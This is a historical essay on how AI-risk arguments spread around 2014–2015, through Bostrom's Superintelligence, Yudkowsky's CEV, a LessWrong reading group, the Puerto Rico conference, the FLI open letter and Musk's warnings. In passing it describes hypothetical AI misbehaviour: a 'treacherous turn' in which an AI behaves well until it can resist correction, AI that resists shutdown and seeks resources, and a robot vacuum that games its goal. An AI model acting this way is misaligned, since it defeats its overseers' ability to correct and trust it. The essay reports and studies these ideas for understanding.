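Optimisation power, a phrase Yudkowsky had used before Bostrom, is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In Bostrom's formula, if the effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, every gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort, and growth can speed up sharply. Bostrom called the formula "merely qualitative", since there are no agreed units for these quantities. People who disagree about takeoff can use it to say whether they disagree about the effort or the difficulty.

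Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A single missing insight could hold up a project for years, and once someone found it, the system might leap from well below human ability to well above it. He also imagined a machine that could read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed. It could master the Library of Congress within weeks, without any improvement to its design. Its owners could also run it on more computers. He concluded that a takeoff would probably be explosive, while conceding that a change so large and so fast had no precedent "outside myth and religion".

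Yudkowsky took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and added a reason to expect it to be fast. Bostrom then turned the idea into an analysis that a sceptic could challenge one part at a time.

### Giving a machine the right values

Yudkowsky had been writing about how to give an AI good goals since *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The title of his 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, states his main conclusion. Bostrom cited both and defended a similar conclusion with an example from moral philosophy. Suppose designers settle on one of the simplest moral theories, that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, and they are right. They still have to tell the machine which brain states count as pleasure, how to weigh intensity against duration, and whether two exact copies of a happy brain are twice as good as one. Bostrom thought a wrong answer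 to any of these questions could be catastrophic.

It would be risky to give a machine even a perfect description of present-day values. A hundred and fifty years ago, law and custom in the American South fully supported slavery. A machine that permanently enforced the values of that time would have made moral progress impossible, and people today have no good reason to think their own values are free of comparable mistakes.

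Yudkowsky had proposed a way round this in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Instead of following a list of values, the AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had developed further together, and would act on that. Bostrom spent about six pages on the proposal and explained its terms one by one:

- If the AI can't predict with confidence what people would want under these better conditions, it should do nothing.
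- It should act only where people's improved wishes broadly agree. It needs less agreement to prevent a specific disaster than to push everyone towards one idea of the good life.
- The procedure runs once and then replaces itself with whatever those wishes call for. That could be a world government, a personal endowment of resources for each individual, or an AI that switches itself off.

One argument for CEV is that it gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. Bostrom imagined a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist, who would hate any compromise between their views. Both could accept CEV, since each believes that better-informed people would come round to his or her side. (They can't both be right about this, so the peace might not survive the result.)

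Bostrom added much of his own to CEV, connecting it to an older family of ethical theories that define "good" by the judgments of an ideally informed and impartial observer. He asked whose wishes the AI should consult, and whether to include those of the dead, future people, animals and digital minds. He also compared CEV with alternatives, such as telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. He treated CEV as a promising sketch and called Yudkowsky's definition "rather poetic".

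CEV is a very clear case of influence, since Bostrom explained the idea and credited Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky published it through his Singularity Institute five years before LessWrong existed. Bostrom also gave several pages to a 2010 paper about software copies of human brains, which Shulman wrote for the same institute. Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for one another, and that a government could staff its police with billions of copies of one loyal mind.

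LessWrong's contribution to the book is harder to establish. *Superintelligence* has a section on "tool-AIs", programs that supply information without pursuing goals of their own, an idea close to one Karnofsky had proposed to Tallinn in 2011. LessWrong's users had certainly read about such questions, but so had many of the 60 people Bostrom thanked.

### Bostrom's own work

Bostrom became interested in superintelligence independently of Yudkowsky, and his paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" appeared in 1998. Fitch's interview with him, *Letter from Utopia*, mentions a background in physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy. It also lists his earlier books, including *Anthropic Bias* (2002), on how to reason from evidence we could have only if we existed to observe it. In 2002 he also defined existential risk as a danger that could wipe out Earth-originating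 intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential, and this became the standard term for what the community feared.

Much of *Superintelligence* comes from this academic work and has little to do with friendly AI. In 2008 Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg published a long technical plan for copying a human brain into software, and in 2011 they published a survey on machine intelligence. In the book, Bostrom compared AI with other routes to greater intelligence, such as selecting embryos and connecting brains to computers. Even this work overlapped with the community's, because he wrote two papers with Shulman, one of them on embryo selection.

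Bostrom also gave convenient names to ideas that had lacked them. He called the independence of intelligence and goals the "orthogonality thesis". In a "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak because it expects people to correct it otherwise, and stops once it is strong enough to resist them. People who had never read the Sequences could now use these terms and cite a page number. Yudkowsky described the book in *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence* as the original book-length introduction to the theory of aligning AI with human values.

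### Reviews and objections

The book sold well for a difficult work of philosophy. According to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* article, it ranked 17th on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August 2014. That place on a specialist list suggests that many more people heard about the book than read it. Bostrom had written it for a younger version of himself, which he thought "could prove a narrow demographic".

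Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). He judged it by far the best work on the subject and thought it had demolished the view that people could safely ignore the risk. He was less impressed by the chapters on what society should do. For example, Bostrom recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but said little about which technologies these were or how to do it.

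Brundage also reported three objections to a rapid intelligence explosion:

- **Hanson** argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many different tasks, using many different mental tools. There is no single place to improve it, so he couldn't see how one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.
- **Katja Grace**, a researcher at MIRI, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. If effort matters so little, an AI that adds its own effort to the project may not speed it up much.
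- **Yoshua Bengio**, a leading deep learning researcher, suspected that AI might hit a "wall" of rapidly growing complexity, which human intelligence may face too. Computers might then match people and have quick access to more knowledge, but individual people might have that access as well.

Bostrom's book contains a partial reply to Hanson. He described a system with one component for general reasoning and another made of specialised tricks. As long as the tricks work better, improvements in general reasoning make no visible difference. Once general reasoning overtakes them, the whole system suddenly starts improving faster, at the pace of its general reasoning. The example shows that a jump is possible, but not that real AI systems are built this way. Brundage thought that settling these disputes would take a more rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved,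 which the field lacked.

Two of these three objections came from people Bostrom had thanked for discussions, and both had long ties to the community. Many outsiders, writing in newspapers and magazines, made the weaker complaint that AI was still very limited. Brundage replied that this missed the point. Bostrom argued that researchers should start early because making superintelligent systems safe might take decades, and he had never claimed that a breakthrough was close.

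Some AI researchers were still unpersuaded. Jan Leike, then a doctoral student in Australia, surveyed the critics in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). He reported that the objections of Ernest Davis, Andrew Ng, Toby Walsh and Neil Lawrence ranged from the claim that human-level AI was very far off to the claim that safety would not be so hard. The second objection is more serious, because an early start only matters if the problem is difficult.

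Ben Goertzel, who had once employed Legg and was trying to build AGI himself, objected to the book's politics. In an essay also called *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) read Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps its restriction to a small group of government-approved researchers. This reading is odd, because Brundage criticised the same book for having so few concrete policies. Goertzel may have inferred restrictions from Bostrom's warnings that Bostrom never worked out in detail.

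### The reading group on LessWrong

In September 2014 Grace started a reading group for the book as a MIRI project on LessWrong. Muehlhauser (2014) listed it first among the news in *MIRI’s September Newsletter*, and The Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014) advertised it to people who followed futurism elsewhere.

In *Superintelligence reading group*, Grace (2014) planned to cover about half a chapter a week. Every Monday at 6 p.m. Pacific time, she would post a summary, notes and questions for members to discuss in the comments. Newcomers were welcome, including people who hadn't read the book. The posts also included an opposing view and suggestions for deeper research, according to the group's feedback form, the *Superintelligence reading group survey*. MIRI planned to turn Grace's notes into a reading guide.

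The group ran for 29 weeks, until the end of March 2015. The counts on LessWrong's *Reading Group* page add up to 1,753 comments, or about 60 a week, spread very unevenly:

| Weeks | Topics | Comments | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | History, forecasts and routes to superintelligence | 734 | 147 |
| 6–10 | Takeoff speed, power and goals | 337 | 67 |
| 11–15 | How AI could go wrong, and methods of control | 207 | 41 |
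| 16–20 | Tool AIs, worlds with many AIs, loading values | 184 | 37 |
| 21–25 | Learning and choosing values | 201 | 40 |
| 26–29 | Strategy and what to do | 90 | 23 |

People were already describing LessWrong as an archive, but it kept a public discussion of *Superintelligence* going for more than six months, which few university seminars could do. The first week drew 233 comments, and most later weeks still drew a few dozen.

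The fall in comments is a poor measure of LessWrong's decline, because reading groups usually lose people as they go on. Interest also depended on the topic. The week on CEV, Yudkowsky's own proposal, was in February 2015 and drew 98 comments, more than any other since week five.

They said much less about strategy, the part of the book that Brundage found thinnest. A busier forum might have helped most there, by working out proposals that Bostrom had only sketched. But the strategy chapters came at the end, when many members had probably dropped out, so the low numbers may be due more to fatigue than to a lack of ideas.

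At least one post reached an academic audience. In his review, Brundage used Grace's objection about funding from her week six notes and cited the LessWrong page. He had submitted a first version in early September, before the group started, so he must have added her point while revising. Grace could have published the same notes on a blog, and Brundage might have heard her view privately, since he also thanked her for comments. Still, criticism posted on the forum in late 2014 could be good enough for a journal to print.

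### Whether Oxford made the argument acceptable

Many people think that Bostrom succeeded because he was an Oxford professor with a university press behind him, while the same argument on a forum looked like an eccentric hobby. His credentials did sway some readers. One Goodreads reviewer cited his Oxford posts, the cover praise from Bill Gates, Musk and Stuart Russell, and Hassabis's name in the acknowledgements as reasons to assume that Bostrom deserved a serious hearing. The Future of Humanity Institute (2014) announced an American book tour with stops at Microsoft's research laboratory and Google's headquarters. Both companies would probably have been less welcoming to an author known only for his posts on LessWrong.

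Leike's account is useful because he was entering AI research at the time. He wrote that serious researchers had avoided discussing human-level AI for decades and had left the subject mostly to "crackpots". He credited "Yudkowsky's and, more importantly, Bostrom's efforts" with getting long-term safety concerns into the mainstream media. He had no obvious reason to play down Yudkowsky, since MIRI had supported Leike's workshops and travel, and he thanked friends for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong.

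But Leike was not writing as a historian. He called Vinge the first person to recognise that AI might threaten humanity's existence, though Wiener and Good had raised the danger decades earlier. His list of well-known scientists who made the subject respectable again starts with the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010, four years before Bostrom's book. He also said Bostrom gave the topic credibility by writing a careful, well-researched book, which is a different explanation from Oxford's prestige.

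An earlier publication allows a rough test of the two explanations. The chapter with Yudkowsky's village idiot came out in 2008, in a book Bostrom co-edited for the same press. It did not make AI risk a mainstream concern, so an Oxford imprint was not enough. By 2014 deep learning was producing striking results, Google had just bought DeepMind, and famous people were recommending Bostrom's book. Superintelligence was also a complete argument by one author, while the 2008 chapter was one contribution to a collection about many kinds of disaster.

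The journalist James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, a popular book about the same danger, in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence*, but it never became the standard reference. Barrat was not an Oxford professor, which fits the prestige explanation, but his book also had much less original analysis. Brundage judged Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous and more complete than Barrat's and earlier academic papers.

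Bostrom's position as an Oxford philosopher didn't win over every reader. An engineer who reviewed the book on Fourmilab complained of philosophers' "long gassy prose" and dismissed much of the second half as fuzzy speculation. His example was an AI that works out its goals from what people would ask for if they were as intelligent as it was. This is essentially CEV, and hearing it from a professor didn't make it more convincing to him.

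Bostrom distanced himself somewhat from the community's older image. He avoided the word "singularity" because of its "techno-utopian connotations", about a year and a half after Yudkowsky's institute had sold the name. But he was open about his connections to the community. He credited Yudkowsky by name on 11 pages of the main text, and the last stop listed for his tour was MIRI's office in Berkeley. Goertzel reviewed *Superintelligence* together with a book of Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays. Anyone who distrusted the community could easily have found out where some of the ideas came from.

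Bostrom's position at Oxford most likely got him a hearing from academics and technology companies that LessWrong could not have got, and the book's quality and timing then accounted for much of the rest of its influence. This gives some support to the view that the argument spread better without the forum's reputation, but much less to the view that the forum's break-up helped, because Bostrom was already running his Oxford institute when LessWrong opened and would have had the same academic title and publisher if all the forum's writers had stayed.

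## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter, January 2015

On 11 January 2015 a new volunteer organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), announced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included leading AI researchers, as well as Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. FLI had held a private conference in Puerto Rico the week before, where the letter circulated among the guests, according to a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Six months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the case for worrying about AI, people who built AI systems seemed to agree with him, though signing a call for research did not necessarily mean they shared all his concerns.

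### How FLI began

FLI had five founders: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, and Victoria Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. They launched it near Boston in May 2014. Tallinn, who had earlier helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, provided seed money and spoke at the launch, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014).

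Krakovna is the clearest link to LessWrong. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna* page, she said she joined the rationalist community in graduate school and became convinced that AI safety mattered, which "also led to co-founding FLI".

Krakovna told the earlier part of the story on LessWrong. The sense of community at a week-long rationality camp inspired her to start going to the LessWrong meetups in Boston. After visiting a shared rationalist house in New York, she proposed one for Boston, and in September 2013 she and her friends moved into a seven-bedroom apartment they called Citadel. At one point she said she cared much less about friendly AI than about building rationality skills, so the community probably changed her mind about AI as well as giving her company.

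Tegmark also had a connection to Citadel. A meetup notice, *Boston / Cambridge* (2013), advertised a talk by him there on 1 December 2013, called "The future of life: a cosmic perspective". This does not show that FLI began at a LessWrong meetup, because Tegmark had other routes to the subject, at least one of which predates the Boston talk. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The future of life* (2013), he was due to give a talk with the same title in Oxford in June 2013, with Bostrom's institute as one of the hosts. He also visited MIRI during a book tour and asked how he could help.

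At least two of the five founders came to AI risk through the community or through Yudkowsky's essays. Krakovna came through a camp, a meetup and a shared house, the kind of in-person life that was drawing people away from the forum in 2013. But living at Citadel also led her to start posting on LessWrong, where she had previously only read. Her case is some of the best evidence so far for the view that dispersal helped, though the forum also contributed, since the meetups were advertised there.

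FLI's founding also fits the view that influence passed to institutions. By mid-2014 MIRI had decided to concentrate on technical research and leave public outreach to FLI, FHI and CSER rather than to LessWrong.

### The conference

About 80 people attended the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of eleven people, none of whom worked for MIRI or FHI. The committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig.

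Staff from those two institutes came as guests. The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, including four who worked at MIRI and six at FHI, together about one in eight. Hanson, Tallinn and Krakovna also attended, and counting them makes the community's share larger. But most of the guests were computer scientists, economists, lawyers, philosophers and people from technology companies. Tallinn, FLI and CSER paid for the event.

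Only part of the programme dealt with the AI risk argument. Separate sessions covered jobs and economic growth, the prospects for human-level AI, and the law on self-driving cars and other autonomous machines. The organisers asked speakers in the session on human-level AI to leave machines' goals until the afternoon. The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", lasted three hours and included talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, and a panel with Yudkowsky, Legg, Vinge and the roboticist Murray Shanahan. On two of the days, guests also had more than two hours for small discussions on the beach.

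FLI kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it. FLI described a stricter version, promising that nobody would share anyone's talk or statements without permission. It later posted files from 13 of the 17 talks, but not from Musk's or Hassabis's. There is no public record of the panels or the conversations on the beach.

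There was good reason for this secrecy, since the subject still had the disreputable image that Leike described, and a professor who speculated about superintelligence in front of a reporter could expect to see the remark in a headline. But because of it, outsiders have to rely on participants' memories to judge whether the conference changed anyone's mind.

### Whether minds changed

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its executive director later that year, described the conference in MIRI's *An Astounding Year*. He arrived expecting people to object to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious danger, but found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. He called the conference the turning point in a year that had begun with fewer than five people working full-time on aligning AI with human interests.

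Soares published this the day before MIRI opened its summer fundraiser, when he had good reason to sound triumphant. The consensus he described is also weaker than the claim he had expected to defend. Someone can agree that many challenges lie ahead and still think that superintelligence is a century away, or that the main challenge is unemployment.

People outside MIRI also thought the conference was important. In *2015*, a review of the year for FLI, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. Belfield (2020) called the conference a "landmark event" in *Activism by the AI Community*. But Conn was writing for the organisers and Belfield worked at CSER, which had helped to fund the conference, so their agreement with Soares is weaker evidence than a sceptical guest's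 would have been.

The guest list may explain part of the consensus. Russell was already on FLI's advisory board, Hassabis and Legg had discussed *Superintelligence* with Bostrom, and the organisers were unlikely to invite many people who thought the subject was silly. Soares may have expected objections because he was thinking of AI researchers in general, but the people in San Juan had already agreed to spend a weekend on the question.

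What people did afterwards is better evidence of the conference's effect. Selman and Horvitz had chaired a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008–09 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, and the panel had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. By the summer of 2015, Selman and Russell had both become official research advisers to MIRI. Musk promised $10 million for safety research at the end of the conference, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, later gave money to the same programme. Two large AI conferences also planned their first sessions on safety. Some of this might have happened anyway, but Selman probably would not have become an adviser if the conference had left him unimpressed.

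### What the letter left out

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. Its signatories described recent progress in tasks such as speech recognition and translation. They expected commercial rewards to attract more investment, and thought AI might even help to end disease and poverty. They therefore recommended more research on making AI safe and useful, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

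People who hold the AI risk argument would agree with that sentence, but it is general enough that a manufacturer of any product would too. The letter contains nothing about superintelligence, an intelligence explosion, human extinction or machines that resist correction. It refers to "potential pitfalls" without naming one. It describes research as timely because AI is progressing and becoming profitable, whereas in the AI risk argument people have to solve the problem early because they may be unable to correct a powerful system later. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down.

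A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI, drafted it, with feedback from Muehlhauser, Hassabis, Horvitz and many others. It contains much more of the argument:

| Step in the argument | Open letter | Research priorities document |
|---|---|---|
| AI may surpass people | Only "increasingly capable" AI | Few researchers could confidently rule it out |
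| Its improvement may be explosive | Absent | A topic for research, next to the AAAI panel's scepticism |
| It may have the wrong goals | AI must do what people want | Discussed at length |
| It may resist shutdown and seek resources | Absent | Discussed as a claim that others have made |
| It may threaten humanity | Absent | Only in a quotation from a Stanford white paper |

The organisers clearly knew the whole argument but chose to put very little of it in the text that most people would read. That made the letter easier to sign. Bengio signed it, although he suspected that AI would run into a wall of complexity. So did Toby Walsh, one of the critics in Leike's survey, and Goertzel, who thought Bostrom wanted to regulate AI too heavily. None of them had to change his mind to sign, because the letter left out the steps they disputed.

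The letter shows that leading researchers considered AI safety a proper subject for research, but not that they expected a catastrophe or even thought one likely enough to worry about. Still, this recognition was a large gain for a community that had struggled to get any hearing. A young researcher could now work on safety and point to leaders of the field who approved.

The need to accommodate cautious scientists does not fully explain the omissions. Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, wrote the Stanford white paper in the table to announce a hundred-year study of AI. In 2014 he asked whether people might "one day lose control of AI systems" to superintelligences that would threaten humanity. He described the danger more bluntly than the letter did, even though the letter came from an organisation that existed partly to prevent it. His study also supports the sceptical view that mainstream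 researchers were taking up the subject without the community's help.

### The research priorities document

The document is Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), and the version of 23 January has about eight pages of text and 95 references. More than half of the text covers short-term problems, such as unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and software that people can trust. The authors divided the technical work into four parts:

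- **Verification** asks whether engineers built the system correctly, according to its specification.
- **Validity** asks whether they specified the right thing to begin with.
- **Security** is about keeping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** is about fixing the system once it is running and turns out to be wrong.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a validity failure with a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Like Bostrom's paperclip system, it has a badly specified goal, but it could do little harm. The example came from Russell and Norvig's textbook, so AI students could already learn about badly specified goals without reading LessWrong.

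"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" then applied the same four headings to systems that might outperform people at most mental tasks. It didn't claim that such systems were likely. It noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and that homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. It argued that if nobody could be confident that the chance was negligible, a modest amount of research was worth paying for.

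Nine of the 95 references are to the community's work, seven to papers from MIRI and two to works by Bostrom. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited all nine in the long-term part, where they make up nearly a quarter of the works cited. They also cited a paper by Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, and MIRI hired LaVictoire two months later.

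Some of these papers defined the problems that the document listed for researchers to solve. One is about "corrigible" systems, which let people switch them off or change their goals. MIRI's researchers wanted to know whether anyone could design a system's goals or decision-making so that it wouldn't resist either. Yudkowsky co-wrote the paper, but his name doesn't appear in the document, which cites it as "Soares et al."

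Another MIRI paper is about an old problem of Yudkowsky's concerning agents that rewrite themselves. Suppose an AI designs a successor and tries to prove that it is safe. The obvious method is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency, so the AI can't prove this about a successor whose reasoning is as powerful as its own. This way, the AI could fully trust only successors that reason less powerfully than it does, which is a problem if they are meant to be improvements.

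All seven MIRI papers date from 2014 or 2015. Soares wrote that MIRI had prepared a series of overview papers specifically for the conference, and these were probably among them. This influence therefore came through MIRI's technical reports. Its staff wrote them after LessWrong's best-known authors had left the forum, and gave them to people they were about to meet. No item in the list comes from LessWrong, and the only older one from the community's own events is a talk on self-improving AI that Omohundro gave at the 2007 Singularity Summit.

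A list of references doesn't always show where ideas began, because researchers prefer to cite technical reports rather than comment threads, even when a report grew out of a thread.

### Signatures and headlines

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories on the day of the announcement. The total was nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI's own page gives "over 8,000" in its text and 11,251 on its counter, presumably because the counter kept updating after someone wrote the text. The page's date, 28 October 2015, is nine months too late.

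In July 2015 FLI published a separate open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. According to Conn, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with over 17,000 other people. The two letters are easy to confuse because several famous people, including Musk and Hawking, signed both.

The first hundred or so names matter more than the total, since later signatories included students, artists and filmmakers. The early ones included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, none of whom is in the conference photograph. Someone probably arranged the list so that readers would see the professors first, although *AI Magazine* presented the early names as being in the order in which people had signed. AI researchers come first, then business people, then MIRI's staff in a row, with Yudkowsky 48th.

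Many reporters read the letter as a warning. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said it addressed fears of AI "developing beyond human control", which the letter never mentions. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists an *Upstart Business Journal* article with a headline about the letter's "apocalyptic undertones". Other people went further and called the research agenda "anti-AI". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) "vigorously contest" that label in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the agenda.

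The open letter was mild, but reporters had reason to connect it with threats to humanity's survival. FLI existed to reduce such threats, and Musk and Hawking, who had both signed, had already warned publicly about AI. A careful letter from that organisation, with those names on it, was always likely to produce alarming headlines. As a result, newspaper readers met a more frightening version of the argument than the one the researchers had signed.

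### Whether a public forum could have done the same

LessWrong was holding its own discussion of superintelligence that week. Grace, who attended the conference, was more than halfway through her reading group there, which anyone could join. The president of AAAI and Google's general counsel both went to Puerto Rico, but it is hard to imagine either of them joining the reading group, even if LessWrong had been busier. They needed an invitation from colleagues they respected and some assurance that nobody would quote them.

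The conference also depended on connections that the forum's decline did not threaten. Tallinn had been worried about AI since before LessWrong opened, and Tegmark had his own links to FHI and MIRI. Krakovna's involvement depended more on LessWrong. Without it, there would probably have been no Boston meetup for her to join, and FLI would have lacked one of its founders. That suggests it was important for the forum to exist by around 2012, but doesn't show that FLI needed it to be thriving in 2015. Soares made a similar but broader claim when he told MIRI's supporters that much of the new momentum could "plausibly be traced back" to early summits and blogs. He gave no examples, though FLI's founding is a reasonable one.

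A forum could have been more useful after the conference. Hanson and Grace, who had both published objections to a rapid intelligence explosion, were in San Juan, but outsiders couldn't learn whether they raised those objections, how Bostrom or Yudkowsky replied, or whether anyone found the replies convincing. A consensus formed privately over a weekend may be sound, but later researchers can't check its reasoning or build on it. They also couldn't easily tell which parts of the AI risk argument the signatories accepted, because the letter had avoided the question.

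Within six months of the conference, MIRI's staff had opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where researchers could post and discuss partial results. They evidently wanted somewhere to argue in public, which supports Salamon's belief that the community still needed a shared place to think. The forum also shows that an institute could build such a place for specialists without reviving LessWrong, although its technical focus made it a poor place for newcomers to ask why anyone should worry about AI at all.

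## Elon Musk's warnings and his $10 million, 2014 to 2015

At the end of the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, promised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for AI safety research. He had been warning about AI in public for about seven months. The money is a large and traceable result of the community's work if his concern came from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. If it came from people who were building AI, the community may only have helped him decide where to give the money.

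Musk has told the story himself, some of it under oath. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, the laboratory he had helped found, and the case went to trial in California in April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity and wanted more than $150 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyer told jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes". It helped Musk's case if jurors believed he had backed OpenAI out of fear for humanity, so his testimony is most useful where older evidence supports it.

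### A conversation about Mars

Musk's lawyer said that Musk had worried about computers becoming smarter than people "since he was a young man in college", according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a 'Terminator Outcome'*. If so, he did little about it until he met Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The News International's *Elon Musk* says they met in 2012 at a conference organised by Peter Thiel, who had invested in both men's companies. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) says Thiel's partner Luke Nosek connected them.

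Hassabis then toured SpaceX, where Musk described a Mars colony as a refuge in case war or an asteroid ruined the Earth. Hassabis replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could follow people to Mars and destroy the colony. According to R&D World, Musk said nothing for a minute and later invested $5 million in DeepMind.

The story is suspiciously neat, but in June 2014, ten years before the lawsuit, Musk gave a reason for the investment that fits it. He told CNBC that he wasn't looking for a return and wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" with AI, which he thought could become dangerous.

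Musk continued to worry about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", in a message listed by Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and once asked at dinner whether Hassabis was evil, according to AI Directory. Brockman was a defendant and had reasons to make Musk look odd, but his testimony is consistent with Musk's own message.

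The community's part in this was indirect. Yudkowsky probably introduced Hassabis to Thiel in 2010, and Thiel's circle then introduced Hassabis to Musk. Hassabis may also have got the point about Mars from Shane Legg, whom he had worked with for years and who knew the AI risk argument well. But the point is simple enough that Hassabis could easily have thought of it himself.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

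In court, Musk gave a different explanation for OpenAI. He said it exists "because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. Page co-founded Google, DeepMind's new owner. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as the AI survived.

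Accounts of this quarrel predate Musk's testimony to the jury. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it an "oft-told story", and in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, FLI's president, described hearing such an argument. Musk dated it to 2015, and Rivlin (2025) places a "bitter argument" between the two men in the summer of that year. Page was a guest at Musk's three-day birthday party in the Napa Valley that July, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023).

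A quarrel with Page in mid-2015 could explain why Musk wanted a rival to Google, but it came too late to explain his worry in 2014 or his gift to FLI in January 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023) complicates this timeline because it describes a similar argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk and Page may well have argued about it more than once. But in Isaacson's version, Musk was passing Hassabis's warnings on to Page, so Hassabis had still influenced Musk before the argument.

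### What Musk said in public

Musk was among the people Bostrom thanked for discussions in *Superintelligence*, so the two had been in touch before the book came out in July 2014. On 2 August Musk recommended it on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The next day he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.)

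Musk had already warned CNBC's viewers in June, so the book can't have started his worry. It probably gave him better words to describe the danger, and it gave him something to recommend to his millions of followers.

Musk gave his most famous warning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 October 2014, when he told an audience of aerospace engineers, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. He guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat", a phrase close to Bostrom's term "existential risk", and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some government oversight.

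In November Musk went further in a comment that appeared briefly on the website Edge. He put the risk of something seriously dangerous "in the five year timeframe", or ten years at most, and said that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was progressing. No catastrophe occurred in the next ten years. Musk seems to have taken his vocabulary partly from Bostrom, who had set no such deadline, and his sense of urgency from DeepMind.

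Musk met more of the community in 2015. Yudkowsky and the staff of MIRI and FHI were with him in Puerto Rico, and that summer he shared a panel with Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI and Stuart Russell at an effective altruism conference at Google, as Conn recorded. He was already worried about AI before these meetings, but the people he met in Puerto Rico may have influenced what he did about it.

Musk also testified that he warned President Obama in 2015, without success. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he told jurors that AI at the time "was not good enough to seem scary smart".

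### Wait But Why

Many people who would never have read *Superintelligence* learned its argument from *Wait But Why*, Tim Urban's blog of very long, funny essays illustrated with stick figures. Urban published "The AI Revolution" in two parts on 22 and 27 January 2015, just after Musk's gift became public. The first part explains why machines might pass human intelligence quickly, and the second discusses whether this would lead to immortality or extinction.

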